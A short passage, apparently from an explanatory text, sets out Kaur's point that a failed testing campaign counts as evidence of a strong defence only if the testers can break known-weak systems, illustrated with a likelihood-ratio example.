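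A failed campaign is also weak evidence of a strong defence if the testers would have failed against any defence, so Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a system with a known weakness. If the testers break 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a strong defence as against a weak one. If they break both kinds equally often, their failure gives no reason to think the defence is strong.
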